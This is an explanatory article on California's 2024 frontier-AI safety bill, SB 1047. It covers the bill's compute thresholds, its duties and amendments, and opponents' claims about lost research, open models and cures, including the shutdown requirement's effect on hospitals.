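# Warnings of lost research, open models and cures in the fight over California's SB 1047

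## The bill of February 2024 and the losses its critics predicted

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, usually called SB 1047, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train such models to check whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and to take precautions if they could not rule that out. Most state AI legislation at the time dealt with what a system produces, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. Kohler (2024) points out in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that SB 1047 instead dealt mainly with how developers build the model. Such a rule can affect everything people later do with a model, including in medicine, and opponents made this argument for most of the year.

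Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the bill's author, which in California means the legislator who carries it. Its sponsors, the outside groups that formally backed it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which was worried about concentration in the AI market; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

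Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August (action history in FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Wiener had by then amended it substantially in response to industry advice (Bustamante 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*), so the Senate had to vote again, and it accepted the changes by 30 to 9 on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

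### Frontier models and training compute

The bill's title uses the term "frontier", which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had defined the summer before. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as then-current examples.

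The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of models that search for toxic compounds, which they would leave to more targeted laws. A program that reads one kind of medical scan is also narrow in this sense. A general model specialised for a narrow job can still meet the definition.

They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, since nobody can say in advance which model will turn out to be dangerous. As a first approximation, they suggested using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which ten thousand of those chips would need about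 a year to perform.

Heim and Koessler's case for tying legal duties to a compute threshold begins with scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Because of these regularities, compute gives a rough forecast of ability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares small developers. But compute tracks risk only loosely. Some very large models may be harmless, some small ones may be dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted thresholds to serve as a first filter, and tests of the model itself to help determine which precautions it needs.

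President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register, had already set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Wiener adopted that figure. He argued, in reasoning the committee staff reprinted, that the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs but were not yet hazardous, so it was prudent to begin testing at ten times that level. The threshold was then well above existing models, and a year later *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still counted no known model above it. The term "frontier AI" has since been used more loosely, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, with no compute threshold.

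### What the February text required

As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) placed its duties on the developer of a "covered model". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it was likely to perform about as well as such a model on the benchmarks the field uses to compare its best systems.

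In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that training a model at the threshold would cost over $100 million and promised that obligations would fall only on "the handful of extremely large AI developers". That was a fair description for 2024. But the February text contained no dollar figure, and the benchmark clause could have covered a much cheaper model in a later year once better algorithms let it perform as well. The committee staff complained that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity". Only later amendments added a minimum cost.

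The catastrophes that the bill addressed went by the name of critical harms. There were four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be crimes if a human did the same;
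- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of these harms and doing so would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. Bad medical advice or a biased diagnosis fell far short of this standard. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, thought $500 million was too high and asked Wiener to drop the figure.

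Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to account for what others might later do to the model, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a special purpose). A developer that could exclude the possibility certified this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the remaining duties. A model weaker than one already cleared could also qualify for the exemption.

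A developer that could not give the assurance had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. It could then train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A coalition of industry associations called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee staff corrected this misreading, explaining that the bill required developers to find out whether they could give the assurance. The staff expected that most could not at that stage and would train under the precautions instead.

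The bill required developers to test a model before releasing it. If the model passed, the developer could release it. If it did not pass, the developer could still release it with reasonable safeguards against anyone using it, or a derivative model, to cause a critical harm. A derivative model is a copy or modified version, including a fine-tuned one. The bill again prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

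The bill required developers to keep re-evaluating their safeguards after release, certify compliance every year if the model had never received the all-clear, and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could order a developer to delete a model only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

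The bill mostly exempted users of AI. Its definition of "developer" excluded end users and companies that build applications on someone else's model, so neither a hospital running a covered model nor a biotech firm that had written its own software around one had any duties. The requirements before training and release also did not apply to anyone who only fine-tuned a covered model. The industry coalition nevertheless wrote that the bill covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers". This claim had a slight basis, because the duties to re-evaluate safeguards and report incidents lacked the exception for derivative models, but the heavy obligations stayed with the original developer.

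### Three predicted losses

Both sides of the dispute accepted that AI could be good for medicine, but they disagreed about what the bill would do to those benefits. When Wiener introduced the bill, he said large-scale AI "has the potential to produce an incredible range of benefits for Californians", and his first example was "advances in medicine". The bill's opening findings made the same point. Wiener did not drop the line as opposition grew, and *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024) still quoted it in mid-August. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, endorsed the bill while describing himself as "still passionate" about AI's potential to save lives.

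Opponents often described what would be lost simply as "innovation". The trade group Chamber of Progress, in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), told senators in March that the bill would "slow innovation". The word covers at least three separate predictions, which came from different people and require different evidence. Each is a forgone-benefit warning, a claim that a rule will prevent or delay something valuable that would otherwise have happened.

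**Lost research.** The California Chamber of Commerce publicised a statement in which academics warned that the bill would harm research by discouraging open-source releases (CalChamber, 2024). The harm would be indirect, because universities rarely train models of this size themselves. Stanford's language-processing group had 68 specialised chips for all its work, while Meta was aiming for 350,000, according to Washington Post figures reprinted by the Senate Judiciary Committee staff. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academia produced three. Academics mainly stood to lose access to models that companies release. The bill also offered them a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which even Chamber of Progress praised, but it would have been created only if a later state budget paid for it.

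An open-weight model, usually called "open source" in the debate, is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Opponents told Fortune (2024) that the bill could stifle open-source developers and leave companies liable for what customers did to their models. The sponsors' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, replied that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the hazardous capabilities. The February text did allow this, but the condition was harder to meet for an open model than the reply suggests. The developer had to allow for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing the safeguards. Since a developer can't control how others modify published parameters, it would have had to vouch for versions it would never see.

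**Lost cures.** *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from Chamber of Progress, excerpts a letter in which a coalition of think tanks wrote that the bill could slow a field with "immense promise" for "improving medicine", among other things. The sentence is hard to test because it mentions no specific treatment or clause of the bill.

Open-weight releases are easy to count, and researchers can report which models they lost access to, but there is no such record of a treatment that never arrived. The bill's text, however, can be checked, which matters because Brookings found that some of the disagreement came from potential misrepresentations of it and some from real differences over how to regulate technology.

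### What a lost cure would take

For the bill to cost anyone a cure, four things have to happen:

1. The bill reaches the model that researchers would have used, or a larger model underneath it.
2. The duties lead the developer to withhold that model, delay it or weaken it.
3. Researchers have no adequate substitute.
4. A result or a treatment therefore comes later than it would have, or never.

The warning about open models would come true if a covered developer merely withheld a model it would otherwise have published. The warning about research also requires that researchers have no substitute for that model, and only the warning about cures requires that the loss affect a patient.

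Under the February text, a university laboratory that fine-tuned an open-weight language model to propose drug candidates would not have been subject to the main duties. The bill also would not have applied to a small model that the laboratory trained only on molecules. It could have affected the fine-tuning project only by regulating the company that made the underlying language model, and only if that model was large or capable enough to be covered.

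The company might then hold the model back. Testing also takes time, though the bill would not have caused all of that delay, because leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test models before release. Vague standards and a perjury clause could also make a company's lawyers more cautious than the law required. The worry is most concrete in biology. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Because the same knowledge can help with medicines and poisons, a company that has to prevent its model from helping with poisons may well train out some of what the laboratory wanted for medicines.

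How much the lack of a new open model matters to a laboratory depends on what else is available. An older or smaller open model might do the job. Paid access to a closed model might too, unless the work involves patient data that the laboratory cannot send to an outside company. For a treatment to be delayed, the lack of the model would also have to be what was holding it up. A drug candidate still faces years of laboratory work and clinical trials, so a few months' wait for a language model might not delay the treatment at all. The loss would be far more serious if the model would have found a compound that nobody was otherwise going to find.

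## March to early August 2024: trade groups, think tanks and investors

Most of the organised opposition to SB 1047 between March and August 2024 came from groups representing technology companies or their investors. Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the bill would have regulated, also opposed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary, they argued that the bill would hamper innovation because it regulated the development of models instead of the harms people cause with them.

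Wiener kept amending the bill during these months, so an accurate criticism could be out of date a month later. The June amendments added a minimum training cost of $100 million and a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and removed the safety determination before training that the earliest letters had attacked.

### Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and "improving medicine"

In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, "stands to catalyze medical advancements" in conditions that have so far resisted treatment, such as Alzheimer's. In the same paragraph, the group promised students conversations with historical figures and the film industry its next American classic. It then warned, "Unfortunately, this bill threatens those advances."

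The letter has footnotes for some other benefits of AI, such as translating government documents, but none for Alzheimer's, and it mentions no drug, laboratory or model. Earlier in the letter, Chamber of Progress argued that developers would have to guard, before training began, against every conceivable harm, including harm from other people's modifications. It called this "effectively impossible" and predicted that development of covered models would halt.

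If that had been right, Alzheimer's researchers would have gone without new large models, but the February text still let developers train such models under precautions. The clause that Chamber of Progress quoted was also narrower than the letter suggested. It covered modifications by outside experts trying to demonstrate a dangerous ability, which is a form of testing, though other clauses did require developers to allow for what later users might do. The association's second argument was that the bill treated versions of existing models more leniently than new models and would entrench the largest companies. If so, researchers would have had fewer suppliers, a much smaller loss than having no new models.

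Chamber of Progress took the phrase about "improving medicine" on its campaign page from a June letter signed by ten people, most of them on behalf of policy organisations such as the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics. These organisations do not sell AI models, and the letter does not name their funders. The letter lists four numbered objections, about certification, compliance costs, the definition of a covered model, and open source. It mentions medicine only afterwards, as one of several things that would suffer if AI research slowed.

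On 6 August the National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter that repeated the line about medicine almost word for word and added climate change. Other sentences match too, so the two letters are hardly independent evidence that experts in different fields feared for medical progress. NVCA represents venture capital investors, who by its count had put $159 billion into Californian AI start-ups since 2020. It also objected to an outdated version of the bill, using the old title and quoting the February requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which the June amendments had removed.

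A week later, on 13 August, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* (2024) gave the only medical example specific enough to check. It cited an "AI-enhanced blood test" that could predict Parkinson's disease up to seven years before symptoms, and called SB 1047 "a threat to such progress". The organisation lists Meta, Amazon and Google on its corporate advisory council.

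The test is real and is described by Hällqvist, Bartl and colleagues (2024) in *Plasma proteomics identify biomarkers predicting Parkinson’s disease*. They measured proteins in blood from 99 newly diagnosed patients and 36 healthy people, and used 70 percent of the samples to train a linear support vector model, a standard statistical method that long predates current AI. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above or below a cut-off. The researchers discarded the least useful proteins step by step until eight were left, so the finished model is essentially nine numbers (eight weights and a cut-off).

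It classified all the remaining samples correctly, though repeated cross-checks on the whole dataset gave a balanced accuracy of 82 percent. The team then tried it on 146 samples from 54 people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's, and it classified 79 percent of the samples as Parkinson's. Sixteen of the 54 had by then developed Parkinson's or a related dementia, and the earliest correct result came 7.3 years before the diagnosis. The model was much worse at telling Parkinson's apart from other neurological disorders, and classified 26 of 42 samples from patients with such disorders as Parkinson's. Hällqvist and colleagues suggest that the test could help find participants for trials of treatments that might slow or prevent the disease.

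SB 1047 could not have affected this model. An ordinary laptop can train one like it in moments, and even a trillion operations would be a hundred-trillionth of the bill's threshold. The model was also not built on top of a larger one. The Center for American Entrepreneurship gave no example in which a large model did the work. Its argument needed one, even if it meant the test only to illustrate what AI in general can do for patients, with large models to do more later.

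Other prominent opponents left medicine out of their arguments. Neither the interview nor the letter that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published over the summer makes a medical claim. The founding members of the AI Alliance, a pro-open-source coalition, include the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group, but its statement against the bill is about start-ups, competition and open source. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, had discussed health care in an earlier statement for the US Senate, where he argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared the technology to an electric motor and the applications to the blender or car built around it. Medical devices were among the applications he said the law should keep safe. His approach would therefore have regulated medical products, which SB 1047 largely did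 not.

### Open models near the frontier

The think tanks conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but in their most specific prediction they described it as "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

Read literally, this was wrong, because a new open model as large as the best of June 2024 would have stayed below the threshold. It makes more sense as a prediction about later frontier models. Once the best models passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, any company that wanted to publish one would have had new duties, and the think tanks thought the liability that came with those duties was incompatible with how people develop and share open-source software. They added that open models had played an essential part in safety research and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This made the warning about lost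 research fairly concrete, because researchers cannot examine a model's parameters through a chat window.

The AI Alliance had objected since May on similar grounds. It expected burdens on open-source development to limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. IBM and Meta launched the Alliance, and Meta had a direct stake because it published the Llama models.

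Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* on 19 June that legal risk would leave open-source AI research in the United States "completely crushed". His firm, usually called a16z, had a financial interest in the issue. It managed over $35 billion, and its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, some of them open-source companies (a16z (2024), in a letter to Wiener of 2 August). Midha's main historical example was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which Google published and OpenAI then built on. But SB 1047 placed no duty on anyone for publishing a design. The bill was much more relevant to his other example, companies such as Meta and Mistral that release trained models for start-ups to build on.

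Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, joined in on 21 June with a letter that more than 140 AI founders signed. Y Combinator wrote that the shutdown requirement and the safety evaluations could amount to a de facto ban on open-source development. Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* that about half of the companies Y Combinator supported were by then working on AI.

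Wiener had answered much of this in advance. On 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that almost all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements", and that the few exceptions would be training models more powerful than any that then existed. He said developers would no longer have to be able to shut a model down once they had released it. In a second letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) pointed to recent amendments that gave the open-source community a seat on the board overseeing the new state office and its own advisory committee. a16z replied that the committee's guidelines could only add to the burden, because courts often use official guidelines to decide what counts as reasonable.

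Wiener was right that the bill covered few developers, but this does not fully answer the warning. A laboratory with no duties under the bill would still get no new Llama model if Meta decided that publishing one was too risky.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly criticizes the bill's opponents, but it partly concedes that the bill could make releasing open models legally risky. A determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find that the unrestricted release of a model with dangerous abilities fell short of reasonable care. Brookings adds that the bill would matter here only where existing law did not already require the same care. A developer whose tests found no such abilities was in a much better position, and in May 2024 Wiener expected this to cover every existing model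 and probably the next generation.

Brookings also concedes that the 16 May version had a real defect, because a model's original developer would remain liable for it however much someone else altered it. Under the June amendments, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from the altered version. Wiener's office had estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, which implies about $30 million for 3 × 10^25. Somebody could thus have spent $20 million retraining an open model, and the company that first published it would still have had some responsibility for the result. Opponents' complaint about liability for other people's modifications was therefore still reasonable after the amendment.

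### The $100 million threshold and start-ups

In his May letter Wiener said that the bill applied only to models "today costing over $100 million". But he admitted that the wording might burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes. The bill still contained the February benchmark clause, which could cover cheaper models. The June amendments replaced that clause with a two-part test, under which a model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

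Midha objected that nobody knew whether training cost included researchers' salaries, data purchases, payments to the people who rate a model's answers, or earlier training runs. The text the committee considered the day before his interview appeared settled most of these questions. It defined the cost as that of computing power, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and excluded salaries and data. It was less clear whether a developer had to include failed or preliminary runs.

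Opponents also contradicted one another about how the threshold would work over time. Midha said that better algorithms and cheaper computing would quickly bring many more models under the bill. The think tanks complained that a company could train a model under regulation while a competitor trained a similar one six months later for less money and avoided regulation. For models trained from scratch, the think tanks had read the June text correctly. If the price of computing halves, a run of 10^26 operations that used to cost $100 million costs $50 million and falls outside the definition. The number of covered models could still grow, but only if companies spent more. a16z cited an estimate that the compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year.

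In its August letter, a16z compared the threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Those controls are a good example of a technical limit that became outdated, but they were based on a machine's speed, while SB 1047's threshold was based on the total operations in a training run. At 15.8 trillion operations per second, the speed a16z gives for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

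One of the letter's two arguments that the bill would catch start-ups was that many AI start-ups, including some in a16z's portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to train their models. Some of these might well have crossed the threshold, and the bill had no exemption for young companies. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, which is usually much less than everything a company has raised. Most people also don't picture a start-up that spends $100 million on one training run when they hear about a threat to "Little Tech", Y Combinator's name for the companies it was defending.

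a16z's other claim was that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", so that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to it. Brookings calls this a misreading of the word "developer", and the committee's definitions bear Brookings out. A developer was someone who trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one with enough computing to create a new covered model. A company that adjusted one for a few thousand dollars was neither. a16z also counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, among them GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Their developers had trained these from scratch, however, and the fine-tuning rule applied only to a model that started from a covered one. No known model was large enough to serve as the starting point.

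Even so, a16z had noticed that the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener's letter of 1 July did not mention this and said that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". The new state office could also have changed the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to readers of his teaching company, DeepLearning.AI, Ng (2024) warned that an unelected board could lower the threshold until small teams had to hire auditors. This was unlikely, because the board would have had to justify the change by the risk of critical harm, but the June definition did not rule it out. The final version of the bill added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning.

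Y Combinator was mistaken in its broadest claim, which suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm, social media recommendation systems, or even "pedestrian software". a16z likewise worried that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence might cover many ordinary tools. The definition was broad, but a developer had duties only if its system also passed the compute and cost thresholds.

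The bill's supporters also had financial ties and affiliations. Fortune reported that Dan Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's AI company and that his Center for AI Safety, which is linked to one of the bill's sponsors, received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to the effective altruism (EA) movement. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of such supporters as "EA just doing EA things".

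### The claim that developers could go to jail

The claim that developers could go to prison annoyed Wiener more than any other claim about the bill. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes Y Combinator as writing that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha said that no rational founder or academic researcher would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to advance the field. Such claims could have discouraged researchers who believed them from doing work that the bill didn't cover.

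The claim grew out of a provision that required developers to certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress noted on its campaign page that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Wiener replied in July that honest mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harms that result from it are not perjury. Brookings agrees, and adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove.

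Chamber of Progress illustrated the danger with a story by Dean Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center. In it, an attacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot to polish an email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. The chatbot's developer is then investigated for perjury. To convict the developer, though, a prosecutor would have to show that it had knowingly lied in its certificate, and the email is not evidence of that.

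By August a16z had conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct, and it fell back on a narrower argument that had little to do with going to prison for a stranger's crime. It said company officers would have to swear to imprecise judgements, such as how much harm a model might cause. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates long and uninformative. This is quite plausible, and a16z cited research on financial disclosures that found something similar. It would have cost companies money and hurt small ones most.

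Wiener's reassurances sometimes went too far. Gardiner and Korte quote him: "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison." But an executive who deliberately lied in a certificate could have gone to prison, as his own May letter makes clear. The final amendments replaced the criminal penalty with civil liability. Brookings doubts that this changed much in practice, since convictions are so rare.

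### Vague duties and lawsuits

The opponents' complaint about vagueness was stronger. In May the Software and Information Industry Association, SIIA (2024), joined other trade groups in calling the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The summer text required developers to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. a16z observed that the bill specified only that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

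Critics often made the standard sound stricter than it was. Midha said developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm, and the think tanks wrote of a guarantee. Neither the February nor the June wording required that. Brookings calls this one of the main misrepresentations of the bill, but accepts that "reasonable assurance" was less well established in law than "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for centuries. The final amendments adopted "reasonable care", so opponents had helped change the bill, partly by misdescribing it.

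Ng described a hypothetical team that releases a model with safeguards it sincerely considers reasonable. A few years later, after views on AI have shifted, an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were inadequate. Ng expected this uncertainty to lead some teams not to release their most advanced products. A law could plausibly hold back a model this way without banning it, although the same argument would apply to any law that requires people to be reasonable.

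Wiener answered that developers already faced this risk. Under California's existing negligence law, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer, whatever the model's size. SB 1047 gave developers more guidance on what care they owed, and only the attorney general could sue under it. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, called such lawsuits normal and noted that people take them for granted with cars, aeroplanes and medicine.

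a16z replied that existing liability is narrower than Wiener made it sound. Most people use software under a contract, and the contract often rules out negligence claims for purely financial losses. This is true, but it matters less for the harms in the bill. Victims of a biological weapon have suffered more than a financial loss, and most of them would never have signed a contract with the developer.

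Wiener was wrong, and a16z right, about when the attorney general could sue. He wrote in his July letter that this could happen only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The June text, as the Assembly committee summarises it, reserved damages and shutdown orders for cases of harm or imminent danger. But it listed civil penalties separately, and Brookings confirms that until the final amendments the attorney general could have sued over negligent safety practices before anyone was hurt. The penalties, which Wiener had called "extremely modest", could reach $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million before labour.

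a16z also raised a problem for companies that build on other people's models, which could include a medical start-up. Such a company had no duties under the bill, but if a court ordered the developer to shut down a covered model, everyone who relied on it would lose it at once. The requirement of harm or imminent danger made such an order improbable. A more everyday worry was that developers would pass on their legal costs, or avoid customers whose work looked risky. The Assembly committee considered the duties "not onerous", in part because they resembled what the largest developers already claimed to do.

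### How far the documents got towards a lost cure

The opponents argued hardest for the second of the four steps that would lead to a lost cure, that legal duties would lead developers to withhold, delay or weaken their models. They mostly reasoned from incentives, but a16z also cited two cases from the summer of 2024. Meta had announced that it would not release a multimodal Llama model (one that handles images as well as text) in the European Union because of the regulations there, and Apple had said it might delay AI features there. These cases show that companies sometimes keep an AI product, even an open model, out of a place whose rules they dislike. But Apple's dispute was over a competition law, and both decisions affected only Europe.

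Y Combinator, a16z and NVCA all predicted that developers would leave California. The state would then have lost jobs and tax revenue, but a developer that moved to Texas could still have trained the same model, and medical researchers could still have used it.

Opponents argued at length for the first step, that the bill would reach the models researchers use, when they discussed start-ups and fine-tuning, but they assumed it for medicine. The only medical model they cited that anyone could look up was the one for Parkinson's, which the bill did not reach. On the third step, the lack of an adequate substitute, the AI Alliance and the Center for American Entrepreneurship predicted that users would have to rely on a few proprietary models. That would mean less choice and probably higher prices, but users would still have models. Neither group considered whether a laboratory could do the same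 medical work with a proprietary model or an older open one.

These documents assume the fourth step. None of them identifies a treatment that depended on a model large enough for the bill to cover, or estimates how long the bill would have delayed any treatment.

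## The shutdown requirement and the health sector's request for an exemption

Gillmore reported on 15 August 2024 that health care and life-science groups wanted an exemption from the bill's requirement for an emergency shutdown switch. They said that health care models were essential to medical operations and that sudden shutdowns could affect patient care. This concern was about existing care, unlike earlier warnings from trade groups and investors about the loss of future cures.

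This warning is much less speculative than the one about lost cures. If a hospital relies on a model and somebody shuts the model down, patients can suffer the same day. But the bill would cause this only if the model were large enough to be covered, the hospital had no backup, and the shutdown applied to the hospital's copy. Legislators rewrote the wording on that last point several times.

### What the bill meant by a full shutdown

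CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks the legislature, summarises successive versions of the bill in *SB 1047* (2024). In every version, before a developer began training a covered model, it had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The timing makes sense because a full shutdown included stopping the training run itself.

The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it did not list situations in which they had to do so. Instead, each developer had to describe in its safety protocol the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide sympathetic to the bill, adds that developers could also choose the method. A company that runs a model only on servers it owns or rents can already stop it, so it would mainly have needed to know where every copy was running and who had the authority to turn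 them all off.

The June text also let a court order a shutdown in cases of harm or imminent danger. The final text no longer mentioned shutdown orders, but it let the attorney general seek an injunction, which could have had the same effect. It did not expressly limit injunctions to those cases of harm or imminent danger, though a judge would normally consider the effect on other people, including patients, before granting one.

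### How the wording came to exclude downloaded copies

Until June, the bill defined a full shutdown as the end of a covered model's operation, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could mean any individual or company. Open-source developers could reasonably read this as every copy anywhere, but developers who publish a model's parameters cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The bill exempted developers from the shutdown requirement only if they could show that the model lacked hazardous capabilities.

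The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of large computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Open-source licences fit that description because anyone can accept them without asking. The standard terms on which companies sell access to chatbots arguably fit it too, so the exclusion might have exempted some of the models the requirement was meant to cover.

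The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Chamber had a point, and it misquoted the licence clause itself, writing "created" where the bill has "granted".

On 18 June the committee proposed a simpler definition of a full shutdown: stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Committee staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model, and that derivatives outside the developer's control would no longer count. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

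The new definition still had a small gap because its wording about control applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. Downloaded copies were probably exempt from the shutdown requirement anyway, since the bill counted even unmodified copies as derivatives. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed the doubt by also applying "controlled by a developer" to the covered model.

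The June committee amendments abolished the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so every covered model now needed a shutdown capability, however well it did in testing. The amended definition of a shutdown also left out stolen copies and copies that had escaped to someone else's machines, although these might be the most important to stop. The bill addressed those cases through its security and incident-reporting requirements.

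### What a shutdown would have done to two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals use the same covered model to summarise patients' records for emergency doctors. The developer sells access to the model online and publishes its parameters. Hospital A sends every request to the developer's servers, while Hospital B has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines. The developer then discovers that people are using the model to plan attacks on the power grid and carries out a full shutdown.

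Hospital A's next request fails. If the hospital has a contract with another supplier and software that can switch between models, the interruption may last minutes. Otherwise doctors have to read the records themselves, which takes longer, and the delay could harm someone in a crowded emergency department.

Hospital B notices nothing, because the developer has no duty to be able to stop its copy and probably couldn't. The hospital may stop getting updates, and it is now running a model that its developer considers dangerous. However, a model's ability to help attack a power grid matters little when the hospital only uses it to summarise records. Under the wording used until June, Hospital B's copy could also have fallen within the definition.

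Hospital B's position would hardly change if it rented machines from a cloud company. The final text required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's machines, but only if the customer was using enough computing to train a covered model. The requirement applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take more than 300,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A hospital renting a hundred of those chips would need about a century to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

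However, a company that ran open models for thousands of hospitals might have been a big enough customer. Its cloud supplier would then have needed to be able to shut down the company's machines, even though the models' original developers had no control over them.

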